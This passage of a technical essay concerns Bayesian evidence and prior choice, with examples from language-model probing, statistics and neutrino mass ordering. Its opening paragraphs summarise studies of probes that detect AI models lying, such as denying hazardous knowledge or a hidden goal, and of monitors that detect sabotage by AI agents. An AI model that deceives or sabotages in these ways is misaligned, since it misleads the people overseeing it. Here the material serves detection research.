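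The extra flexibility does not consistently improve the results, but it sometimes changes the conclusion. For Gemma's denials of hazardous knowledge, for example, it turns a backwards result into roughly chance. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so such differences may not be reliable.

The choice of training data had a much larger effect. On Mistral's denials of hazardous knowledge, a linear probe trained on other lies scored 0.12 when it read the model's response to a follow-up question. A linear probe reading the same position scored 0.95 on half of the test set after training on the other half. The low scores therefore don't show that the model lacks a linear signal for this kind of lie.

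Studies that used only linear probes found similar effects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained some probes on cases where the true answer was also the one the model had to give. These probes scored near zero on deceptive answers, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored 1.000. The first probes' training data did not distinguish truth from compliance, so inductive bias determined which one they learned, as it does when there are no labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance.

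Flexible probes may still make better detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads many layers and words at once. They report that both more training data and more probe capacity improved the detection of sabotage by AI agents. A monitor only has to detect sabotage, so the probe can compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it all from the model.

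One of their tests limits how much of the result could come from the probe alone. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The small transformer probe distinguished their representations with a score of 0.995. Since the text had the same structure in both cases, the probe must have relied on some difference inside the models. This is good evidence that the information was present, although the test didn't examine whether either model used it when writing the denial.

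## Can the data choose the prior?

An analyst who doesn't know how wide to make a prior can treat the width as a setting, calculate the evidence at many widths, and keep the width with the highest evidence. Statisticians call this evidence maximisation, or empirical Bayes. If $\nu$ stands for the prior's adjustable settings, the method chooses

$$\nu^* = \arg\max_\nu \int \ell(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid \nu)\, d\theta .$$

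Choosing the prior's width from the data solves the problem of scale from the earlier example, where representation B held the same numbers as A divided by 10. The penalty on the probe's single weight is smallest when $1+P\tau^2 = P\hat w^2$, where $\tau$ is the prior's width, $\hat w$ is the best-fitting weight and $P$ is the precision with which the data determine it. Since $P\hat w^2$ is 400 for both representations, the best width is about 2 for A and 20 for B, and the penalty is 3.5 nats for each, without any rescaling of the vectors. When both widths were 1, A's penalty was 96 nats smaller than B's.

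The method is popular because it takes little computation and uses only the training data. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses an exact formula for the evidence to set a prior scale for each block of terms in a simplified physical model, instead of searching for the scales by simulation. *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (2026) recommends the method because the analyst does not have to hold back data for validation.

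The data don't always single out one prior, though. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) tunes two settings: the prior's overall tightness and its extra tightness on links between different economic variables. In two of its three systems, the first setting can double from 0.15 to 0.3, with the second adjusted to match, and the evidence still stays within a factor of ten of its maximum.

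The best width can also be zero. For a single weight, this happens when the estimate is less than one standard error from zero. The prior then fixes the weight at exactly zero. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) warns of this when estimating how much a set of unknown means vary, and puts a mild prior on their variance to improve the estimate.

A more serious drawback of evidence maximisation is that, in a hypothesis test, it can never favour the simpler hypothesis, the null. An alternative whose prior has zero width is the same as the null, so the alternative with the best-fitting width always has at least as much evidence as the null. In Lovric's example of 50 observations whose mean is two standard errors from zero, maximising the evidence gives a width of 0.245, the one most favourable to an effect.

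### Scoring each representation under its best prior

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, apply this method to probes. They treat a representation and a probe together as one model of the labels, and score the representation by the highest evidence it reaches over a family of probes and priors:

$$\text{score}(R) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; p(\text{labels} \mid R, P) .$$

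Each $P$ specifies a probe's architecture and a prior over its weights. The family $\mathcal{P}$ contains linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. All have Gaussian priors centred on zero, and the method learns a separate prior width for each layer's weights and each layer's biases. Immer and colleagues call this learning the weight decay, which is the strength of the penalty that corresponds to the prior. Each representation can therefore get the probe and prior widths that suit it best, whereas most earlier studies compared representations using the same probe.

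They ran this on 28 tasks. Some concerned single words in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese, such as identifying part of speech, tense, number or case. Others asked for the grammatical relation between two words, and four asked about the meaning of English sentences or passages. The main results were:

- Random vectors never scored higher than pre-trained representations, and the best probe for them was always a linear one that predicted the most common label.
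- FastText beat BERT on tense, and on every single-word task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText's use of word fragments suits Turkish, which builds words from many small parts.
- BERT won on case in every language but Turkish, and on grammatical relations throughout.
- T5, another pre-trained language model, scored highest on all four sentence tasks, though on three of them the representations differed little.
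- For single words and grammatical relations, the best probe for anything but random vectors usually had a hidden layer.

The random vectors were an easy test because Immer and colleagues drew a new one for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors held no information about the labels. Voita and Titov's copy of ELMo with random weights is a harder test because it kept the trained word embeddings. The fastText results are more informative, since a researcher who assumed that newer models encode grammar better would not have expected them.

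### The family of priors is still a choice

Immer and colleagues say that the method of Pimentel and colleagues is "dependent on the choice of a complexity metric, whereas ours is not." With their own method, Immer and colleagues don't have to choose between rank and the nuclear norm, or pick a prior width by hand. But they do choose the family of priors, and that choice can change which representation looks simpler.

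Take the earlier example of a property that a probe can read from the first of 768 coordinates, and a rotated copy that spreads it evenly over all of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the coordinates vary equally and independently, let the one useful weight be 100 standard errors from zero before the rotation, and let the best value of every other weight be exactly zero. These are the lowest penalties that evidence maximisation can reach:

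| Family of Gaussian priors centred on zero | Original representation | Rotated representation |
|---|---|---|
| One width shared by all 768 weights | 1,370 nats | 1,370 nats |
| A separate width for each weight | 5 nats | 1,370 nats |

The two representations are equally simple under a shared prior width, but the original is far simpler under separate widths, because the method can switch off 767 of its weights. Choosing between shared and separate widths therefore means choosing a complexity measure, even though every width is fitted to the data. Immer and colleagues used one width per layer for their comparisons and separate widths only to examine which weights a linear probe needs to identify English parts of speech. They found that every representation had a group of weights that the prior pushed to zero.

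Separate widths can also fit noise. Suppose a probe has 1,000 useless weights, each of which the data determine independently. By chance, about 317 of the estimates will lie more than one standard error from zero. Evidence maximisation with separate widths keeps all of these, and the log evidence is about 120 nats higher than it would be with every weight correctly set to zero.

If the family also lets the centre of the prior move, the complexity penalty disappears. The prior can then shrink to a point at the best-fitting weights, where the evidence equals the maximum likelihood, the upper bound that Llorente and colleagues proved. For the coin with eight heads and two tails, the best uniform prior centred on 0.5 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 and favours an unknown bias over a fair coin by 2.4 to 1. If the centre can move as well, the range shrinks onto 0.8 and the odds rise to 6.9 to 1, which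 only compares the best fits. Random vectors would then tie with BERT whenever a probe was flexible enough to memorise the training labels.

Immer and colleagues avoid this by keeping every prior centred on zero. This convention is sensible, but it comes from the analyst, not the data.

One could average the evidence over the candidate priors instead of picking the prior with the highest evidence. With $k$ candidates and equal weights, the average is at least $1/k$ of the highest evidence, so averaging lowers the log evidence by at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or 3.3 bits for ten widths. This removes the unfair advantage over the null, because the alternative's evidence can now be lower than the null's. Averaging also requires weights for the candidates, and Llorente and colleagues observe that the problem has then moved "to another level". The problem is often milder at that level, since changing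 the weights among ten reasonable widths usually matters less than changing the width itself.

### When the highest evidence picks a worse model

Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the missing penalty with a Gaussian process. This is a prior over functions that an analyst specifies through an average function and a rule for how strongly nearby values are related. They used a small neural network as the average function and trained it by maximising the evidence. The network overfitted the training points, and the model made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. The Occam factor didn't prevent this because it depends on the spread of the functions around their average, not on the average itself.

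Evidence maximisation can also underfit. Suppose a model's best weights are large, some small weights fit moderately well, and everything in between fits badly. A prior wide enough to reach the best weights also covers the bad ones, so a narrow prior around the moderate fit can have higher evidence. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated data from Gaussian processes and estimated how quickly the functions varied. On average, the estimates implied functions that were too smooth, especially with fewer than 20 points. More data removed the bias in both cases.

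In a third experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared two fixed models, one with all nine frequencies and one with only the first three. Both had Gaussian priors of width 1 on every coefficient. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better from about 50 data points onward, but the evidence favoured the three-frequency model until there were 297. Narrowing the prior for the higher frequencies, to match how the data had been generated, raised the nine-frequency model's evidence above the three-frequency model's and barely changed the nine-frequency model's fit.

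For image classifiers, the prior's width determined whether higher evidence went with higher accuracy. Lotfi and colleagues ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on the CIFAR datasets. With a prior width of 0.1, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. At widths of about 3 and 32, they tended to be less accurate, and this tendency was stronger at 32, although the width had little effect on accuracy. Learning a single width from the data made the correlation positive across all 25 networks, but it was still negative among the convolutional ones alone. Learning a width for each layer gave a stronger positive correlation. Immer and colleagues' probes also use a separate width for each layer, which counts in their favour, but Lotfi and colleagues know of no general rule for how many widths to learn.

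Part of the trouble may come from the Laplace approximation, which both groups used to estimate the evidence. It fits a bell curve to one peak of the posterior. A hidden layer of 100 tanh units has many identical peaks, because swapping two units, or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit, leaves the output unchanged. There are $100! \times 2^{100}$ such arrangements, so counting only one peak can understate the log evidence by up to 625 bits per hidden layer. Linear probes have no hidden units and so avoid this error. Correcting it would strengthen Immer and colleagues' finding that probes with hidden layers often do best.

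### Conditional evidence

The chain rule splits the log evidence into a sum of predictions, and the first few, where the prior has most of its effect, can outweigh everything that follows. Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping them. Conditional evidence starts the sum at observation $m$, so the model trains on the first $m-1$ observations and the analyst scores its predictions of the rest:

$$\log p(y_m, \dots, y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) .$$

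Lovric's example shows how much this helps. Suppose the 50 observations have a standard deviation of exactly 1. The right-hand column uses five observations for training and averages the log Bayes factor over every possible choice of those five:

| Prior width | Using all 50 observations | After training on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 to 1 for an effect | 1.5 to 1 for an effect |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 for an effect |
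| 100 | 96 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 for an effect |

The reversal disappears, and a prior as wide as 100 does no harm. But training on a single observation isn't enough, because a prior width of 0.8 then gives 1.3 to 1 for an effect, while a width of 100 gives 1.6 to 1 against.

In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, conditional evidence favoured the nine-frequency model after training on 85 points. It also correlated positively with the accuracy of the image classifiers at both large and small prior widths. When they used it to tune Gaussian processes built on neural networks, it outperformed evidence maximisation on small datasets, but the advantage shrank as the datasets grew. Tuning a model to maximise conditional evidence still fits the model to the held-out points, so it doesn't prevent the kind of overfitting that the learned average function produced.

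ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* questions whether conditional evidence adds much to an ordinary validation test. A validation test scores every held-out label with the same trained model, while conditional evidence lets the model learn from each held-out label before predicting the next. The article found that the code for the first version of the image-classifier experiment had computed a validation score by mistake. Lotfi and colleagues replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected results were qualitatively the same, and that most of their other experiments used exact calculations.

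They also reported that conditional evidence tracked accuracy better than validation loss did, but they computed that loss from a single set of weights. When the article instead computed validation loss from predictions averaged over many sampled weights, it did better than conditional evidence. For choosing a classifier that won't keep learning after training, validation loss therefore seems at least as good as conditional evidence, and it is easier to compute.

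### Partial, intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors

Statisticians had used the same idea since the 1990s to make improper priors usable. A partial Bayes factor divides the Bayes factor for all the data by the one for a training set:

$$\mathrm{BF}(\text{test} \mid \text{train}) = \frac{\mathrm{BF}(\text{all})}{\mathrm{BF}(\text{train})} .$$

The arbitrary constants in the improper priors appear in the marginal likelihoods of both the full data and the training set and cancel, so recording the bead's displacement in micrometres no longer changes the result. The analyst still has to choose the training set, usually the smallest that makes the posterior proper.

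With a uniform improper prior in Lovric's example, one observation is enough for training, but the result depends heavily on which one is used. If the training observation is 0, the other 49 favour an effect by 1.04 to 1. If it is 2, which wouldn't be unusual in a sample like this, they favour the null by 7 to 1. The intrinsic Bayes factor reduces this dependence by averaging over many training sets, but it takes more computation.

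The fractional Bayes factor avoids splitting the data. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power $\beta$ and uses the result in place of a training set, so each model's score is

$$\frac{\int \ell(\theta)\, h(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int \ell(\theta)^{\beta}\, h(\theta)\, d\theta} ,$$

where $h$ is the improper prior. The analyst has to choose $\beta$, which is roughly the fraction of the data spent on training. For a test of whether a mean is zero, with a uniform improper prior, the Bayes factor for the null works out as

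$$\mathrm{FBF}_{01} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}(1-\beta)\right) .$$

Writing $1/\beta = 1 + k$ turns this into the earlier formula for an ordinary bell-curve prior centred on zero. Choosing a training fraction is therefore exactly the same, in this test, as choosing a prior width. For Lovric's data the correspondence is:

| Fraction $\beta$ | Equivalent prior width | Result |
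|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 4.3 to 1 against an effect |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | Even |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.9 to 1 for an effect |
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.9 to 1 for an effect |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.2 to 1 for an effect |

The fraction is still easier to defend than a prior width. It has no units, and an analyst can adopt a standard value before knowing anything about the size of the effect. Here, any fraction from 0.1 to 0.9 favors the same model. But the preference reverses at almost exactly 0.02, the fraction for the smallest possible training set, one observation out of 50.

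### What cross-validation gains and loses

In cross-validation, an analyst repeatedly holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and scores the predictions. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log evidence is a sum of such scores. Let $S(p)$ be the average log probability that a model gives to a held-out observation, over every way of holding out $p$ of the $n$ observations. Then

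$$\log p(D) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p) .$$

The evidence therefore measures how well the model predicts from training sets of every size, including zero. Mattei finds it a bit odd to hold out as much as the whole dataset. In the term $p=n$, there is no training data, so the score depends only on the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that, on average, a tenth of the terms use less than 5 percent of the data for training.

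Immer and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to prefer evidence when comparing representations, since computing the evidence amounts to very thorough cross-validation. Fong and Holmes instead recommend leaving out the terms with little training data. As defaults, they suggest training on 10 percent of the data, 50 percent, or ten observations per parameter if that is less than 10 percent.

They tested this on 100 points from a straight line with noise, comparing a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. These are the log scores with a prior of width 100 on the slope and curvature, rescaled to the full dataset so that the rows are comparable:

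| Share of data used for training first | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the log evidence) | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 10 percent | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |
| 50 percent | −153.21 | −149.68 | −150.08 |
| 90 percent | −153.06 | −149.35 | −149.53 |

The evidence wrongly selects the constant, while training on just 10 percent of the data first is enough to select the straight line. But the line's lead over the needlessly complex quadratic falls from 1.39 to 0.18 as the training share rises from 10 to 90 percent. By then the quadratic's extra term has been estimated as close to zero, so the quadratic predicts almost as well. Fong and Holmes cite an earlier proof that holding out one observation at a time can fail to reliably select the right linear model, however much data there is. Llorente and colleagues likewise warn that choosing models by their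 predictions doesn't generally guarantee finding the true one.

The analyst also gives up some of the consistency between batches that the Bayes factor's defenders value. Reordering observations within the training set or within the test set does not change the conditional evidence, but moving an observation from one set to the other does. Averaging over splits removes this dependence on the split but requires training many times.

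No single training share works everywhere. In a simple regression with 64 inputs, ICLR Blogposts compared three combinations of prior width and noise level. The full evidence didn't identify the combination that predicted best. Conditional evidence with half the data for training identified it only after about four fifths of the 500 observations had arrived, and other splits favoured different combinations. *Prevention of Overfitting on Mesh-Structured Data Regressions with a Modified Laplace Operator* (2025) says evidence maximisation favours constrained models with little computation, but warns that it can both underfit and overfit.

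Lotfi and colleagues offer conditional evidence as a better guide to how well a trained model will predict, not as a fix for prior sensitivity, which they don't consider a defect. Dropping the early predictions removes much of the prior's influence. But in probing, it also removes much of the information about how easy the property is to extract, because representations often differ mainly in how quickly probes learn from them.

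## How can an analyst show that a result does not depend on a convenient prior?

The simplest safeguard is to fix the prior before using the labels, and to publish it. If the null hypothesis is simple, meaning that it gives a definite probability to every possible dataset, this limits how often chance can produce strong evidence against it. Write $p_0(D)$ for the null's probability of the data and $p_1(D)$ for the alternative's evidence under some prior. If the null is true, the Bayes factor against it has the expected value

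$$\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\frac{p_1(D)}{p_0(D)}\right] = \sum_D p_0(D)\,\frac{p_1(D)}{p_0(D)} = \sum_D p_1(D) = 1 .$$

The last sum is 1 whatever the prior, because the evidence is a probability distribution over datasets. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches $1/a$ with probability at most $a$, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses this to turn any such quantity, called an e-value, into a test with a known error rate. An analyst who rejects the null only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 will reject a true null at most 5 percent of the time.

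If the null is true, a code fixed in advance is at least $k$ bits shorter than the null's code with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 9.3 or more only if at least nine tosses land the same way. This happens 2.1 percent of the time, well below the limit of 1/9.3, or 10.7 percent.

The guarantee fails if the analyst picks the prior after seeing the data. Always concentrating the prior on the observed share of heads gives an average Bayes factor of 4.66 for ten tosses of a fair coin. This equals the sum in the normalised maximum likelihood code, because both add up the best-fit likelihoods of all possible sequences. For a probe that can fit any labelling, the sum is the number of possible labellings, so the limit becomes useless. Choosing among a few priors does less harm. The best of $N$ Bayes factors can't average more than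 $N$, so trying ten fixed priors and reporting the most favourable one raises the limit on the error rate at most tenfold.

The analyst may also keep collecting data and stop at any time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that every Bayes factor against a simple null defines a test martingale, a running score that starts at 1. If the null is true, the score's expected next value equals its current value, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/a$ is still at most $a$. But the analyst must report the score at the time of stopping. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) treats the highest score reached along the way as an exaggeration of the evidence and gives formulas for shrinking it.

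### What a fixed prior leaves open

If the null has unknown parameters, it needs its own prior, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) points out that the Bayes factor's expected value is then 1 only on average over the null's prior, and can be higher at particular parameter values. Suppose the null is that a coin does not favour heads, and the analyst puts all of the null's prior on a 0.1 chance of heads. The alternative is a 0.6 chance of heads. A fair coin satisfies the null, but each toss multiplies the Bayes factor against the null by 6 for heads or 0.44 for tails, an average of 3.2. Over ten tosses, the expected Bayes factor is about 120,000.

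For regular models, the analyst can choose the alternative's prior freely but must then use a matching prior on the null to restore the guarantee. The R package safestats provides tests with this kind of guarantee, including a t-test, for some common problems with unknown parameters. Comparing two representations is harder, because each has a probe with thousands of unknown weights and neither probe is a natural null.

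The guarantee also doesn't stop a vague prior from favouring the null. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, describe the mirror-image result, in which the odds for the null average 1 when the data come from the alternative. If the true effect is drawn from the alternative's prior, the odds for the null will reach 96 to 1 at most once in 96 times. But in Lovric's example of 50 observations, effects of 100 standard deviations are typical under a prior of width 100. If the true mean is 0.28 standard deviations, about half of all samples will give odds of at least 96 to 1 for no effect, even if the prior was published in advance.

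### Sweeping the prior

A sensitivity analysis tests whether a result depends on the choice of prior. The analyst recalculates the Bayes factor over a range of prior widths for several families of prior and plots the results. Readers can then see where the preferred model changes and judge whether a reasonable person might hold a prior on the other side of that point. In Lovric's example, the Bayes factor would cross 1 at a width of 0.99 for a bell curve and at a scale of about 0.7 for a Cauchy prior, so the data don't settle whether there is an effect.

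JASP, a free statistics program, draws this kind of plot for its Bayesian t-test, showing the Bayes factor against the width of a Cauchy prior. The R package priorsense instead strengthens or weakens the prior slightly and measures how far the posterior moves. That is useful for estimation but can miss a Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior. In the earlier bead example, widening the prior a hundredfold moved the estimate only from 2.97 to 3.00 standard errors but changed which model the Bayes factor favored.

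A sweep is only as good as the range it covers, and an analyst can choose a range that stops just before the flip. One can instead calculate the most extreme result over a whole class of priors. Edwards, Lindman and Savage did this in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963), and Berger and Sellke added further classes in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987). For a test of whether a mean is zero, the best odds that any prior in each class can give for an effect are:

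| Class of priors | Estimate 2 standard errors from zero | Estimate 3 standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Any prior | 7.4 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Symmetric around zero | 3.7 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Symmetric, never rising away from zero | 2.6 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 2.2 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

The values in the symmetric row are half those in the row above because a symmetric prior puts as much probability on the opposite side of zero from the estimate as on the same side. In the third row, every prior is a mixture of uniform priors on intervals centred on zero. A mixture can't do better than its best component, so the analyst only needs to find the best interval. When the estimate is two standard errors from zero, that interval extends about 2.85 standard errors on either side of zero.

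These bounds can settle some arguments even when people disagree about the prior. For a result two standard errors from zero, anyone who claims more than 2.6 to 1 support for an effect must believe that the effect was more likely to be some particular size than to be small. But the bounds limit only the support for an effect, and limiting support for the null requires a limit on the prior's width. If everyone accepts a bell-curve prior with a width between 0.1 and 1, the support in Lovric's data ranges from 2.2 to 1 for an effect to almost exactly even.

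### Checking what a prior predicts

An analyst can use a prior predictive check to set limits on the prior's width. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and judges whether the simulated data are plausible. This can be done before seeing any labels. For Lovric's test with a prior of width 100, 99 percent of the simulated studies would have a true effect larger than one standard deviation. Few people who study small effects would find that plausible in their field.

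The check is more revealing for probes, where nobody has intuitions about individual weights. Take a probe that chooses between two labels using 768 coordinates, each with a typical size of 1. Under a Gaussian prior of width 10, which Pimentel and Cotterell used, the weighted sum that determines the label has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{768} \approx 277$. Before training, the probe would be more than 99 percent confident about nearly 99 percent of words. This prior favors neither label, but it strongly favors confident predictions. A width of 0.036 reduces the standard deviation to 1, so the probe gives the first label a probability between 27 and 73 percent for about two-thirds of words.

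Prior predictive checks catch absurd scales but not favouritism. A prior concentrated on weights that already solve the task would simulate perfectly sensible labels.

### Default priors with stated criteria

Analysts who have no beliefs about the parameters can use a default prior, which at least prevents them from designing one for the occasion. Llorente and colleagues describe priors built by formal rules as informative but not subjective. The difficulty is that statisticians have proposed many. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian Model Choice with Application to Variable Selection*, observe that decades of proposals had not produced agreement, so they started from the properties that a default prior should have:

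1. **Basic.** The prior on any parameter that only one model contains is proper, and not so vague that almost all its probability lies outside believable values.
2. **Model selection consistency.** If one of the models is true, its probability goes to 1 as data accumulate.
3. **Information consistency.** If the data fit one model ever better than the null, the Bayes factor grows without limit.
4. **Intrinsic prior consistency.** A prior that depends on the sample size settles down to a fixed proper prior as the sample grows.
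5. **Predictive matching.** A sample too small to distinguish two models gives them equal evidence.
6. **Measurement invariance.** The units of measurement don't affect the answer.
7. **Group invariance.** If a transformation, such as rescaling all the data, leaves the form of every model unchanged, the prior preserves this.

The third criterion excludes some priors that look harmless. In a regression with an unknown noise level, Zellner's g-prior, a common bell-curve prior, makes the odds against the null approach a finite limit as the fit becomes perfect. With ten observations, one predictor and the usual setting of $g = 10$, the odds can't exceed 14,641 to 1. Jeffreys recommended the heavier-tailed Cauchy prior for this reason.

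Bayarri and colleagues regard matching across models of different sizes as the most important requirement. A prior scale that is wrong by a factor of 2 matters little for one parameter, but in 50 dimensions it changes the Bayes factor by a factor of $2^{50}$. One toss can't tell us whether a coin is fair, so matched models should give heads the same probability on that toss. A uniform prior on the bias meets this requirement because it gives heads a probability of one half, the same as for a fair coin. A prior concentrated on 0.8 fails, because a single head would already favour the biased coin by 1.6 to 1. Pimentel and Cotterell similarly require a probe's predictions to start out the same with and without the representation.

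When an analyst is choosing variables in a linear regression with Gaussian noise, the criteria largely determine the prior. No comparable derivation exists for neural probes, whose hidden units make many weights redundant. For these probes, the criteria can rule out some priors, but the analyst still has to choose among the rest.

### A dispute over neutrino masses

Efstathiou warned cosmologists in 2008, in *Limitations of Bayesian Evidence Applied to Cosmology*, that evidence is not very informative when physics gives no good reason for the priors. A later dispute about neutrinos tested most of the safeguards above. Neutrinos are very light particles with three different masses. They change type as they travel, at rates that depend on the differences between the squared masses. Experiments show that two of the masses are close together, with squares differing by $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ eV²,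 and that the square of the third differs from theirs by about $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ eV² (the electronvolt, eV, is used here as a unit of mass). The third mass is the heaviest in the normal ordering and the lightest in the inverted ordering, so the three masses must add up to at least 0.059 eV in the normal ordering and about 0.10 eV in the inverted one. Surveys of galaxies and of the early universe's radiation put an upper limit on the sum.

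Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, combined the neutrino mass differences with a limit of 0.13 eV on the sum of the masses and reported odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering. They assumed that the logarithms of all three masses came from one bell curve, and averaged over its centre and width.

Much of the preference for the normal ordering comes from the logarithm. An experiment measures a squared mass to within some range $\delta$, which corresponds to a range of $\delta/(2m^2)$ in $\ln m$. The middle mass is at least 0.0087 eV in the normal ordering and about 0.05 eV in the inverted one, so the same measurement allows a range in $\ln m$ about 33 times as wide under the normal ordering. Simpson and colleagues get odds of 32 to 1 from a plain logarithmic prior without any cosmological data. Averaging over the distribution's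 width lowers the odds to 2.6 to 1, because a narrow distribution makes all three masses nearly equal, which fits both orderings. Adding the cosmological limit raises the odds to 42 to 1, because nearly equal masses have a large sum and the limit rules most of them out.

Within weeks, Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, traced the result to this prior. The prior favours masses that are either far apart or nearly equal. Once cosmological data have excluded nearly equal masses, little room remains for the inverted ordering, which needs two similar heavy masses and a lighter one. In other analyses they cited, the two orderings had equal odds before the cosmological data were included, and the odds for the normal ordering were only 2 or 3 to 1 afterwards.

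A short calculation supports the lower figure. If the cosmological likelihood is a bell curve centred on zero, a 95 percent limit of 0.13 eV implies a width of 0.066 eV. Comparing the lowest possible sums gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.099^2 - 0.059^2}{2 \times 0.066^2}\right) \approx 2 .$$

The same cosmological data favour the normal ordering by a factor of about 2 when one compares the best fits, but under the logarithmic prior they raise the odds in its favour from 2.6 to 42, a factor of 16.

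Simpson and colleagues could reasonably have replied that their prior treats the three masses alike, so it gives the orderings exactly equal odds before anyone measures the mass differences. Schwetz and colleagues wanted equal odds after that measurement, so the two sides were answering different questions. Someone who believes that a common process spread the masses over many orders of magnitude should accept much of the 42 to 1, but the 2 or 3 to 1 is the right figure for someone who has no view on where the masses came from and wants to know what cosmology adds.

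Simpson and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis. Favouring narrower distributions reduced the odds from 31:1 to 17:1 at a slightly looser cosmological limit, and replacing the bell curve with a flat-topped distribution made very little difference. Both tests kept the logarithmic scale, the choice that mattered. *Neutrino masses and their ordering* (2018) varied that scale and found strong evidence only with logarithmic priors on all three masses.

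The argument resumed when *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022) reported odds from 140 to 1 to over 2,000 to 1 under two very different priors. Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022) replied in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering* with five ways of setting up the masses, whose Bayes factors differed by up to a factor of 33. As a useful control, they used identical mass differences for both orderings and left out cosmological data and any preference from the oscillation experiments. A neutral prior should give no preference in this test. Three of the five gave none, but the other two, both logarithmic, favoured the normal ordering.

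Cosmological limits have since tightened to 0.064 eV, below the inverted ordering's minimum, if dark energy has a constant density. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Evident*, now report decisive odds under four priors and describe the exclusion of the inverted ordering as driven by the likelihood. Their published likelihood lets us divide each result into its parts. Comparing the best fits, cosmology favours the normal ordering by a factor of 12, and they multiply by 21 for the oscillation experiments. What remains is the ratio of the two orderings' Occam factors:

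| Prior on the masses | Reported odds | Ratio of Occam factors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prior, linear in mass | 510 to 1 | 2 |
| Common distribution, linear in mass | 2,300 to 1 | 9 |
| Independent masses, logarithmic | 11,000 to 1 | 44 |
| Common distribution, logarithmic | 11,000 to 1 | 44 |

The odds favour the same ordering under all four priors, which is much better than in 2017. Under the logarithmic priors, however, the Occam factors still contribute more than the cosmological fit. The factor of 21 is puzzling, since the cited oscillation result corresponds to $e^{4.7}$, or about 110. Using 110 would multiply all the odds by about five and leave the last column unchanged.

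They also use the data to compare the priors, and find odds of 4,700 to 1 in favour of the 2017 prior over the reference prior. These odds depend heavily on the highest mass that the priors allow. Raising the maximum from 0.5 to 1 eV makes the odds about 30 times larger, because the reference prior's density at the actual masses falls with the fifth power of the maximum. The reference prior therefore does badly mostly because of a cutoff that the analyst chose.

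*Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (2025), the source of the tighter limit, used a uniform prior on the lightest mass and found a Bayes factor of only 10, close to the 12 from the best fits. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds that cosmological data can't separate the orderings if dark energy changes over time. Jimenez and colleagues still report odds of more than 40 to 1 in that case, but their likelihood implies a cosmological factor of only 2, so nearly all of the preference comes from oscillation experiments.

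Those experiments can test the ordering without a prior on the masses, and they now provide the stronger evidence. *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (Esteban, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that a global fit favoured the normal ordering, with much of the preference coming from neutrinos produced in the atmosphere. *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (JUNO Collaboration, 2026) combined accelerator measurements with data from the JUNO reactor experiment in China and reported a Bayes factor of 10.18. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (Jin, Argüelles and colleagues, October 2026) excluded the inverted ordering at 3.3 standard errors, or 3.9 with JUNO's data.

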